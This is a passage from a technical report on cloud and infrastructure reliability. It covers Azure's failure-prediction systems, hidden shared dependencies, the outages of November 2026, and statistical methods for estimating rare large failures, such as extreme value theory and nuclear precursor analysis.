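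Before Azure acted on such warnings, the software once gave a machine a 70% chance of failing, and nobody did anything. The machine crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline for more than an hour, including one that had started there after the warning. Microsoft describes a case in which software began moving five virtual machines off a machine 11 minutes after predicting a disk failure. Each paused for at most 1.6 seconds. The emptied machine then failed a disk test and went for repair.

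Engineers often don't know which response to a warning works best, so Narya tests several. It assigns responses to suspect machines at random, including doing nothing in some tests, and counts the interruptions that follow. For some kinds of fault, it then uses the most effective responses more often, while still trying the others occasionally.

In March 2020, the hardware failures Narya targeted caused 26% fewer interruptions than they would have under Azure's old policy. The old policy also acted on predictions, so the full benefit of predictive maintenance may be larger. In one experiment, moving work off machines that reported a disk controller error and sending those machines for repair reduced interruptions by about 28% compared with taking no action.

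About 79% of Narya's warnings were correct, and it caught about 51% of the failures it was meant to predict. At those rates, for every 1,000 such failures it would catch 507, miss 493 and raise about 131 false alarms.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that monitoring can reduce routine failures. The experiments can't show an effect on large failures, because they compare individual machines over 10 to 30 days, and a region-wide failure would hit every group at once. Levy and colleagues also chose to count interruptions instead of lost time, partly because long incidents had become rare.

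Narya can use up spare capacity because it often stops new work from going to a suspect machine. Its measure of harm doesn't include this lost capacity, so engineers limit how many machines it can block at once. The limit was justified because outdated rules sometimes flagged many machines in a short time.

### RESIN and slow memory leaks

Memory leaks are hard to detect because a machine's memory use rises and falls with its workload, and a leak may take weeks to become obvious. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that detects leaks by analyzing millions of Azure machines together. For each program, the system counts how many machines fall in each range of memory use. It raises an alarm if a recent count is more than three standard deviations above its earlier average.

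Suppose a program normally uses more than 1 gigabyte on 200 out of 100,000 machines, with a standard deviation of 20 machines, and the alarm sounds above 260 machines. A leak that adds a gigabyte on another 100 machines raises the count to 300 and triggers the alarm, even though average memory use across all machines has risen by only 1 megabyte.

RESIN then records which parts of the code request memory without releasing it, and sends the developers a ticket. In one case, a program checked its settings every five seconds, and each check left a small object in the operating system's memory. The program's own memory use was not high, so an engineer checking only that would have missed the leak. While developers work on a fix, RESIN restarts the leaking program or, if necessary, reboots the machine.

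Between September 2020 and September 2021, reboots caused by low memory fell 41-fold (about 98%). This before-and-after comparison has no control group. RESIN had been running since late 2018 and the rate was already falling, so it is unclear how much of the later drop RESIN caused.

The evidence on detection is better. RESIN filed 564 tickets in 14 months, and of the 291 that developers marked as resolved, only 7 were false alarms. Lou and colleagues found four leaks that it had missed or detected too late. In 11 of the 14 cases they followed up closely, developers used RESIN's report to find the cause.

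But developers resolved only about half of the tickets. Lou and colleagues suggest one explanation: RESIN's automatic restarts make a potentially severe leak look low-risk, so developers put it off while they fix problems that seem more harmful. This would be the masking that the thesis describes, occurring even in a very good monitoring system. Nobody has measured how many tickets stay unresolved for this reason, and some developers fixed leaks without updating the ticket.

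### Gandalf and unsafe updates

Bad software updates are a well-known cause of common-mode failure because they can reach every machine. Azure therefore installs updates in stages, starting with test machines and small regions. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that monitors this process for faults that appear soon after an update and mostly on the machines that received it. The software makes a first decision in about five minutes, keeps looking for slower problems over a 30-day window, and can stop an update automatically.

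Over eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on Azure's host machines. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and no update of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional updates to the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, of which 37 were correct, and missed two real problems. Recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which here is 37 out of 39, or 95%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which matches the share of approved updates that were safe.

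Gandalf sometimes detected problems that experienced staff dismissed. It stopped one update because of faults in a different component, but the team responsible for the update said the faults were unrelated. The release manager overrode Gandalf and let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update had caused the faults.

Azure used part of the benefit from Gandalf to deploy updates faster. The time needed to install an update everywhere fell by more than half, which leaves less time for slow faults to appear. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update. If a fault takes 36 hours to appear, the update will still be in its first stage when each stage lasts two days, but will already have reached the second when each lasts one day.

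### Have large failures become rarer?

Azure replaced its separate prediction services with a combined system, AFPD, in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it reduced reboots by a further 36%, but they don't explain what they compared to get that figure. Another paper, *Early Bird* (2024), reports predicting failures up to 20 minutes sooner than conventional methods, which could be enough time to start moving virtual machines.

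| System | Fewer routine failures? | Earlier detection of hidden problems? | Fewer large failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narya | Yes, in randomized tests | Yes. The model gave a median warning of 2.4 days | Not measured |
| RESIN | Probably, from a before-and-after comparison | Yes, typically within two hours of a leak becoming clear | No severe outages from leaks in 2020 or 2021, but no comparison |
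| Gandalf | Probably, since it stopped many faulty updates | Yes, including faults that appeared days later | No high-impact outages from host updates in the period studied, but no comparison |
| AFPD | Yes, by Microsoft's account | Yes. Customers can get up to seven days' notice | Not measured |

None of these systems' results show that monitoring made large failures rarer. For example, if leaks had previously caused a severe outage every two years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going two years without one even if monitoring had no effect.

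Gandalf comes closest, because the failures it stopped could have spread to the whole cloud. If even one in 50 of those 155 failures would have become a large outage, Gandalf prevented about three large outages in eight months. However, staff or older safeguards would have stopped some of the failures without it.

Large incidents have continued at Microsoft despite this monitoring. Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' websites, had two in October 2025. Microsoft says that on October 9, a manual clean-up bypassed a protection system that had blocked some faulty data, and the data spread. InfoQ (2025) reports that on October 29, a faulty configuration change stopped many servers from loading properly. Microsoft told customers, as quoted in The Stack, that a software defect had let the change skip its safety checks. Microsoft has since finished its planned fixes to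 how configuration changes spread.

These outages match both halves of Hochstein's conjecture, since one involved a manual repair and the other a faulty safety system. Like other incident reports, these accounts omit any outages that monitoring prevented. More recently, Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records a networking incident that began on September 30 and affected several regions for nearly six hours.

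Monitoring can also miss a defect that produces no symptoms until the load is high enough, like the one behind the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Gandalf monitored updates for at most 90 days, but monitoring for longer would not have helped much in this case. RESIN and Gandalf both rely on a fault appearing on some machines before it affects the rest. If a defect affects every machine at the same load, there may be no early cases to detect.

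### When monitoring exposes a fault and when it hides one

Suppose a program leaks 1 gigabyte of memory a day. Software restarts the program when it has leaked 8 gigabytes, and the machine would crash at 10. The program restarts every eight days, which takes a few seconds. Then an update increases the leak to 8 gigabytes a day, so the program restarts daily, and users still don't notice.

Suppose the software that does the restarting fails for 12 hours. With the old leak, each machine's memory use grows by half a gigabyte and none crashes. With the new leak, it grows by 4 gigabytes, so every machine that was using more than 6 gigabytes when the software failed crashes. If the machines' memory use was spread evenly between 0 and 8 gigabytes, a quarter of them crash.

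Restarts alone hide this danger. A monitor would expose it by reporting that restarts had become eight times as frequent and identifying the code responsible, but someone would still have to fix the code. RESIN provides much of this information, but its unresolved tickets show that reported problems don't always get fixed. For hardware, AFPD also supports the repair itself by sending technicians a diagnosis along with the machine and arranging for spare parts to be ready.

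A workaround can also move a fault somewhere else. RESIN found a memory leak in Azure's firewall software caused by another program that kept crashing. Each time that program restarted, it created its firewall rules again without deleting the old ones. The restarts kept the program running while the firewall's memory filled up.

Judging a maintenance system by its interruption count can reward workarounds over repairs. In Narya's experiments, returning machines to service after a waiting period, instead of sending them for diagnosis, halved the interruptions from one type of storage error. This makes sense if the fault was temporary, but the observation period was at most 30 days, too short to catch a fault that returned later. When a firmware update fixed a faulty driver in mid-2020, Narya's measured reduction in interruptions shrank because there were fewer failures left to prevent. A manager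 who judged Narya only by that reduction could have mistaken the repair for a decline in Narya's performance.

Monitoring also has to keep working when the system it watches fails. Narya once lost several critical signals because another team had changed their format. RESIN once left its own data collection running by mistake, which set off its leak alarms. Engineers caught both problems. Lou and colleagues also cite a 2012 AWS outage that began with a memory leak. The existing memory monitor raised no alarm.

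Prediction models can also lose the feedback they need to stay accurate. Once software has moved the work off a suspect machine, nobody learns whether the machine would have failed unless someone tests it. If engineers retrain the model on records in which few suspect machines fail, it may classify machines with the same warning signs as healthy. Engineers can help prevent this by testing the machines they remove and by leaving a small random share of suspect machines alone, as some of Narya's experiments do.

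### Physical equipment and AI agents

It is unclear how well the cloud results carry over to grids, railways and aircraft. Azure can move work off a suspect machine in seconds, but a utility that takes a suspect transformer out of service needs another way to supply its customers. The utility also has much less data. If it owns 300 large transformers and 1% fail each year, its model has only three new failures a year to learn from. But mechanical wear often develops slowly and engineers understand much of the physics, so warnings could come earlier than they do for disks.

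AI agents that diagnose incidents could help with the tickets that developers never get to. To benchmark these agents, designers typically plant a known fault in a test system and score whether the agent finds it. A good score is evidence that an agent can speed up diagnosis, but not that it makes large failures rarer, because the tests include only faults the designers thought of and the agent's data usually arrives intact.

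A benchmark could test for fragility more directly by including a leak that automatic restarts have been hiding, or a fault that disables part of the monitoring. It should give an agent more credit for identifying the cause and recommending a repair than for restoring service, which a simple restart can often do.

### A comparison that could settle the net effect

To find out whether monitoring reduces fragility overall, a cloud company could assign whole clusters of machines to one of three arrangements at random:

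1. Software corrects faults automatically, and staff hear only about failures that users notice.
2. Software corrects faults automatically and reports their causes and trends, and staff must repair the underlying problem by a deadline.
3. Software reports causes and trends, but staff make the corrections themselves.

Comparing the first two would show what reporting and repair add, and comparing the last two would show the effect of automatic correction. Managers should be free to change spare capacity and staffing in each cluster, because any cuts they make are part of the effect.

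After about two years, the company would put every cluster through the same controlled tests, such as higher loads, the loss of many machines and the failure of the automation itself. It would record the point at which users lose service. Suppose clusters under the first arrangement fail when they lose 10% of their machines, and those under the second fail at 15%. If past records show that a cluster loses at least 10% of its machines once every five years and at least 15% once every 20 years, the first arrangement would lead to four times as many large failures. For each arrangement, the company could add the expected harm from large failures to the harm from routine ones, then compare the totals.

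The clusters would have to be independent enough that a failure in one did not spread to the others. The company would also need to test faults that affect monitoring in every cluster at once, because random assignment can't reveal a weakness all the groups share.

Where random assignment isn't possible, a company could use existing records. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical method, double machine learning, to recommend actions for unhealthy machines. Such methods try to separate the effect of an action from the reasons for choosing it. They can adjust only for recorded conditions, which is a serious weakness if the automation has been hiding others.

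## How can hidden shared dependencies be found?

Running two copies of a service doesn't protect an operator from common-mode failure if both copies need the same thing. Two data centers may belong to the same supplier or the same cloud region. Two programs from different vendors may check passwords with the same credential service, contain the same version of a software library, or install updates on the same night.

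### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long had to put numbers on this problem, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Their simplest tool, the beta-factor model, splits each unit's probability of failure, *Q*, into two parts. A fraction *β* comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one unit at a time. The probability that two units both fail is then

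*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)².

Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 0.001. If their failures were independent, both would fail one time in a million. With a *β* of 5%, shared causes produce one in 20 of each pump's failures. The probability that a shared cause disables both pumps is then 0.00005, and the probability that both fail separately is about 0.000001. Joint failure is therefore about 51 times as likely as independence implies, and shared causes produce 98% of joint failures.

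A third identical pump would reduce the chance of losing all the pumps by less than 2%. Halving *β*, for instance by buying the second pump from another manufacturer, would nearly halve that chance.

Automation can make an old estimate of *β* far too low. Suppose software prevents 90% of the failures that affect one pump at a time, but none of the shared ones. Each pump then fails 86% less often, but joint failures fall by less than 2%, and *β* rises from 5% to 34%. An engineer who still used 5% would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of about seven.

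The model is crude for larger groups. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for PTC's reliability software, whereas a bad update might reach only three servers out of ten. US nuclear risk studies mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. These models give separate probabilities to two, three or more units failing together, and engineers estimate those probabilities from a national database of past events.

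Someone also has to decide which components belong in a group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says that members of a group usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Similarity is a reasonable guide for pumps but a poor one for online services, where two very different programs can depend on the same third program.

### A login that depended on one region

The AWS outage of October 2025 exposed a hidden shared dependency. Customers of Redshift, the data-analysis service, can log in with an account from AWS's central identity system or with a "local" account. Redshift called a service in Northern Virginia to find out which groups a central user belonged to, even when the customer's data was on another continent. AWS reports that when that service failed, customers in every region could not run queries with central accounts for about an hour and a half, though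 local accounts kept working.

A customer with one copy in Frankfurt and another in Oregon would have lost this login method on both. The customer could not easily have found this out beforehand, because the call took place inside AWS. AWS describes the call as a defect, so its engineers presumably had not intended the dependency.

### Four ways to map dependencies

Researchers can map some dependencies from outside. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) examined which companies provided DNS, certificate checks and content delivery (copies of a site's files on servers near its users) for 100,000 popular websites. It also traced the providers' own providers, which exposed indirect dependencies.

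About 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside provider, and the three largest providers of a service could affect 50–70% of sites. Counting indirect dependencies increased the reach of some providers by up to 25 times. But some of these dependencies are less dangerous than "critically" suggests, because many browsers will load a page even if they can't check whether its certificate is still valid.

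*Each at Its Own Pace* (Kumar, Asif and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of measurement for the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries. The share of sites that used an outside provider ranged from 19% to 76%, depending on the country and the service, so a global average can misstate one country's exposure. Neither study could measure private networks or calls between a company's internal services.

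An operator can audit its systems from inside. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) built INDaaS, a tool that lists the network equipment, hardware and software behind each copy of a service, then searches for the smallest sets of components whose failure would stop every copy. Suppose copy A needs switch 1 and a certain library, and copy B needs switch 2 and the same library. The tool would find that either the failure of both switches or the failure of the library alone would stop both copies. The shared library makes the redundancy incomplete. An audit like this misses whatever the lists leave out, and a list of installed software would probably not have included Redshift's call to Virginia.

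Tracing records the calls that programs make. Software attaches an identifier to a request and logs each service that handles it. Because this produces a lot of data, operators often record only a sample. The first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing tool, recorded about one request in 1,024. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in a million uses an unusual dependency, this sampling rate gives about a 1% chance of recording one of those requests on a given day. A dependency used only when a backup takes over won't appear in any trace until then.

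The fourth source is a supplier register, which lists a company's contracts and what each one supports. It covers suppliers that never appear in a trace, such as maintenance contractors, but has little technical detail.

| Shared dependency | Measurement from outside | Internal audit | Traces | Supplier register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Only for public services such as DNS | If the lists include it | If a program calls it | If there is a contract |
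| Region | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Usually only the country |
| Software version | Rarely | Yes | Only if logged | No |
| Credential service | Rarely | If the lists include it | Yes, when a program calls it | Only as a supplier |
| Update schedule | No | Not usually | No | No |

None of the four helps much with update schedules. An operator would have to compare the change calendars of its two copies, including suppliers' automatic changes, and space the updates far enough apart for faults to appear in one copy before the other is updated.

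Deliberately cutting off connections can expose dependencies that the maps miss. AWS could run a test system in another region, block its calls to Northern Virginia, and see what stops working. This could reveal that the login depends on Northern Virginia even if nobody suspected it, but only if someone logged in with a central account during the test.

### The register that EU financial firms must keep

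The largest official map of this kind comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For each contract, they record the provider, the function it supports, whether that function is critical, and how hard the provider would be to replace. For critical functions, they also list important subcontractors.

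Combining firms' registers can reveal shared dependencies that no single firm could see. Suppose ten banks each buy payment software from a different vendor, and seven of those vendors run on the same cloud. Each bank's register would list only its own vendor and cloud. A regulator with all ten registers would see that one cloud failure could interrupt payments at seven banks.

In 2025, national regulators collected the registers and passed them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and markets. The authorities assessed how many firms relied on each provider, how important those firms were, whether the provider supported critical functions and how easily firms could switch. After giving providers a chance to object, the authorities designated 19 of them as critical on November 18, 2025, which brings those providers under direct EU oversight. The list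 includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as the data-center company Equinix and the financial data company Bloomberg.

The map is only as reliable as the firms' entries. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of almost 1,000 registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. Even perfect entries would not have shown the Redshift problem, because a contract with AWS doesn't reveal which region handles a login.

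Registers also miss tools that staff use without permission. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Only one reported no unapproved use of AI, and it had blocked such tools early. The researchers warn that unapproved use creates undocumented third-party dependencies. AI features that vendors add to existing products can also escape assessment.

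### The outages of November 2026

In the five days after Microsoft 365 failed on November 12, 2026, US flights were halted nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) were among the organizations that had trouble. Many people suspected a common cause. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes".

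Clayton also said that organizations were patching security flaws on a "much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). These statements are compatible. One faulty patch could have hit every organization, although nobody has found evidence of that. Alternatively, pressure to install many different patches quickly could have made each organization more likely to have its own outage.

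The second possibility has a plausible mechanism. AI tools now find security flaws much faster, and attackers have similar tools. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a security executive says that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately gave Congress this explanation, but the report relies on three unnamed people.

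The triggers reported so far support it for only one outage. This table follows Hochstein's list of nine incidents and uses the details known in November.

| Organization | Reported trigger | Was it a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defect in a July update, exposed by high load | Purpose of the update not disclosed |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Probably a new router, after which connection attempts flooded the network | No sign of it |
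| Workday (payroll software) | Backup site wrote to live databases | No sign of it |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware systems | Unknown |
| NSA | Patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language | Yes |
| Apple | Internal update | Unknown |
| Anthropic, United Airlines, Marriott | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Microsoft's update had been running for months, so it was not a rushed fix from that week. Microsoft also found that the defect existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online, not in standard Windows, so it probably didn't cause the other outages. The NSA case does have a link to AI, because AI had helped find the PHP flaws (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

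### Coincidence or common cause?

One test is to ask how often such a cluster would happen by chance. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, gives figures from Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints. Large outages, in which one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, happen slightly more than once a week on average, but there were four that week.

Suppose large outages occur independently at a steady rate of 1.2 a week. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen, the chance of four or more in a given week is 3.4%, so about 1.8 weeks a year should have that many. A week with four outages is therefore not suspicious in itself if nobody chose that week in advance. The chance that at least one run of seven consecutive days in a year has four or more is about 98%.

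Two other weeks in the past year had more than four large outages, while this calculation predicts only 0.4 such weeks. Large outages may therefore cluster somewhat more than they would by chance. One of the two was Christmas week, so a seasonal change in demand could be a shared cause unrelated to patches.

A different count gives a far more alarming answer. Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, searched for significant disruptions at nationally important institutions and found seven in the 87 days before the cluster, then nine in six days. At the earlier rate, the chance of nine or more in a given six-day period is about one in 400 million.

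But reporters and readers were looking much harder for outages that week than in September. If the search found only a third of the earlier outages, and three of the nine in November would have gone unnoticed in a normal week, the chance rises to about one in 260. A year has 61 six-day periods, so the chance of at least one such cluster in a year would be about 20%. These corrections are guesses, but they show that the result depends mostly on how the list was compiled.

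The count can't rule out the patching explanation either, because patches could cause more outages without making them cluster. Suppose patches normally cause 10% of outages. If organizations installed eight times as many patches, each as risky as before, total outages would rise by 70%. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, yet Downdetector recorded few outages that month, and the large outages it records have generally become rarer since about 2022.

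This evidence against a big effect so far is not strong. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so eight times as many fixes doesn't mean eight times as many installations. Organizations may also install patches weeks after their release. Downdetector relies on public complaints, so it would not register the failure of a classified network.

A better test would use organizations' own change logs. For each outage, investigators could check whether the organization had installed an emergency patch in the previous three days, then look for patches in three-day periods when the same organization had no outage. If patches preceded 30% of the outages but only 15% of the comparison periods, the odds of an outage would be about 2.4 times as high after a patch. Patching would then account for roughly 18% of the outages, provided nothing else differed between the periods. Organizations may patch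 more during busy weeks, for example, so the comparison periods should have similar levels of traffic and other maintenance.

Nobody outside the affected organizations has these logs. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the US board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and the organizations have largely been left to investigate themselves. An investigator who sees only one organization's logs can find a bad patch but can't tell whether patching caused the cluster.

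### Dependence on a few AI providers

AI companies could become a shared dependency of the tools that operators use to recover from outages. Suppose an operator buys incident-response agents from two vendors, and each agent is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be unavailable at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But if both use the same company's model, and that model causes 0.4 of those 0.5 percentage points, both would be unavailable at the same time for about 35 hours a year. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction of each agent's downtime is *β*, which here is 80%.

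Anthropic's errors on November 13 affected its chat site, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. A company that planned to use one of these as a backup for another could have lost both.

How much this matters depends on what the AI does. In the Australian interviews, unapproved use was mostly people asking public AI tools questions, and there was no evidence of safety-critical use. An outage of those tools would be an inconvenience. An outage would be more serious for an operator whose AI agents handle most routine faults, because faults would keep occurring while the agents were down.

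The EU's 2025 list of critical providers includes no company whose main business is AI models, although it does include AWS, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to such models. Operators could ask each vendor which model its product uses, where that model runs and what the product does without it. They should also check that an agent meant to repair a cloud region doesn't depend on that region.

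### The security risk of a central map

A complete map of shared dependencies would show an attacker which single target could disable the most services. If the map were stolen, one break-in could expose the weaknesses of a whole industry. Keeping it secret would help protect internal dependencies such as Redshift's login, which attackers can't easily see, but they can measure public ones such as DNS themselves.

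A regulator could limit the damage by holding only a map of suppliers, while operators keep the technical details and test them under supervision. But the regulator would then miss dependencies that don't appear in contracts.

INDaaS can also use cryptography to measure how much two providers' dependencies overlap without either revealing its list. If each depends on 100 components and 20 are the same, they share 20 out of 180 different components, or 11%. A customer choosing a backup could pick the provider with the least overlap. However, a minor library and a credential service count equally, so a pair with 5% overlap could be more dangerous than a pair with 11%. The providers also wouldn't learn which components they share, so they would need to disclose more before they could remove the dangerous ones.

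## How can tail risk be estimated when few failures are recorded?

An operator that finds a hidden shared dependency still has to judge how likely it is to cause a large failure, usually without having experienced one. A long run without large failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and every way of learning more about the risk requires extra assumptions.

### What a clean record proves

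If large failures happen independently at a steady rate of *λ* a year, the chance of going *T* years without one is *e*^(−*λT*). This chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 10 years without a large failure, the bound is 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. It takes about 300 years without one to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 100 years.

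Thirty similar systems could provide those 300 years in a decade, but only if they fail independently and conditions stay the same. Suppose 600 operators use one AI agent, and its vendor replaces the underlying model every six months. Each model can accumulate 300 system-years without a failure before it is replaced, which is good evidence about failures that hit one operator at a time. But a flaw in the model could hit all 600 at once. The record covers only half a year for that kind of failure, so the upper bound on its rate is six a year.

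Counting incidents instead of years doesn't help. Microsoft's AI agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents by August 2026. If none of its actions had caused a large outage, the bound would be 3 in 1.5 million. That rate is small, but it still allows three large outages in the next 1.5 million incidents.

### The limits of reliability testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, someone with no prior opinion about it should put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is therefore 50%, and the chance of a failure in the next year is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Claiming higher reliability requires evidence beyond the failure-free record.

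Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so part of the earlier record no longer applies.

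Some complex systems achieve excellent reliability records. US telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

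Most infrastructure operators need much less than that. A rate of one large failure in 100 years is about a one-in-a-million chance per hour, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. But confirming that rate would take 300 years, longer than most operators can wait.

Engineers often try to reach high reliability by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the versions are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where shared errors occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of finding none, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

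Such shared errors are common. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by people who never communicate tend to fail on the same ones.

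### Two systems with the same record

Two systems can have the same failure record but very different risks if one is exposed to a condition that affects many faults at once. For example, systems A and B might each face 1,000 faults a year, with automation normally absorbing 99.9% of them. Each year, system B also has a 2% chance of a condition, such as a flaw in the repair software, that cuts its absorption rate to 50% for the whole year.

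| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reach users in a normal year | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of the shared condition | None | 2% |
| Faults that reach users in a year with the condition | Not applicable | 500 |
| Long-run average per year | 1 | 11 |

The chance that system B goes 10 years without the condition is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If it does, both systems will have handled about 10,000 faults and let about 10 through. An analyst could estimate the normal absorption rate very precisely from that many faults, but would have only 10 years of evidence about the condition. The analyst would need to observe system B for about 148 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

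### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events larger than any on record from the pattern of the moderately large ones. Hydrologists use it for floods. For many kinds of data, the amount *y* by which an event exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* sets the typical size of the excess, and *ξ* sets how quickly larger events become rare. Suppose a company has five outages a year longer than 10 minutes, with *σ* = 10 minutes, and wants to know how often to expect one longer than 10 hours.

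| Value of *ξ* | Expected frequency of a 10-hour outage |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Once in 69,000 years |
| 0.5 | Once in 190 years |
| 0.8 | Once in 25 years |

Ten years of records would contain about 50 outages. If the best estimate of *ξ* from those was 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the company could not rule out any row of the table.

Automation makes this worse by truncating the data. Suppose it ends every outage within 30 minutes, and the recorded lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 30 minutes. The best-fitting curve then has a *ξ* of −1 and gives any outage longer than 30 minutes a probability of zero. This correctly describes how long outages last while the automation works, but the curve contains no information about outages in which the automation fails, because none are in the data.

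An analyst can partly avoid this by applying the method to the automation's corrections instead of to the result. In the server room with the clogged filter, the temperature would suggest that nothing extreme could happen, while the fan's speed would show weeks when the fan was close to its limit. This approach still assumes that the largest disturbances have the same causes as moderate ones.

### Counting faults before correction

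Logs of retries, restarts and other corrections give analysts far more data than the failures that users notice. If faults in system A doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the number that reached users would rise from one a year to two, a change that could take years to detect. But the monthly count of all faults would rise from about 83 to 167, far more than the variation of about 9 normally expected by chance.

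Fault times can also reveal shared causes. If 1,000 faults a year were independent, only about one pair a year would occur in the same minute. A log with 50 such pairs would be strong evidence that many faults were related. Related faults matter because automation that easily handles faults one at a time may not be able to handle many at once.

Fault counts can mislead when automation causes some of the faults it then handles. The Azure storage server that kept crashing and rebooting would have produced many log entries from one problem. A software update can also change what the system records as a fault.

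Counting faults would not distinguish system B from system A before the condition arrived, because both have 1,000 in a normal year. System B's operator could use the count to estimate how bad a failure could be, since 500 faults would get through if the automation stopped absorbing half of them. To estimate how likely that is, the operator needs evidence about what could disable the automation.

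### Precursor analysis at US nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets evidence about tail risk from near misses at nuclear plants. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program studies events that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts enter each event into a model of the plant, which contains the possible sequences of failures and their probabilities. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and calculate the chance that the rest of a sequence would have followed.

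The result is the event's conditional core damage probability. If equipment was out of order but was not needed during that time, analysts instead calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million.

Adding up the results gives an estimate of how often core damage should occur. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write the calculation in roughly this form:

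core damage frequency ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / reactor-years of operation,

where each *p* is the conditional probability for one precursor. For example, suppose a cloud region has had no large failure in 10 years but has had three near misses, with conditional probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.5%. The estimate is 0.125/10, or one large failure in 80 years. The clean record alone could show only that the rate was probably below one in about three years.

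NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) describes how a storm in August 2020, with winds of more than 80 miles an hour, damaged all six power connections to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety equipment. Debris clogged a cooling water strainer for one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

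The analysts treated the loss of outside power as certain and its restoration within 12 hours as impossible. They also treated the strainer as clogged and a fire pump as out for maintenance. Both generators had worked, but they could have failed that day, so the analysts kept their normal chances of failing. The average estimate of the chance of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. In the most likely sequence leading to core damage, both generators and two systems for pumping water into the reactor failed.

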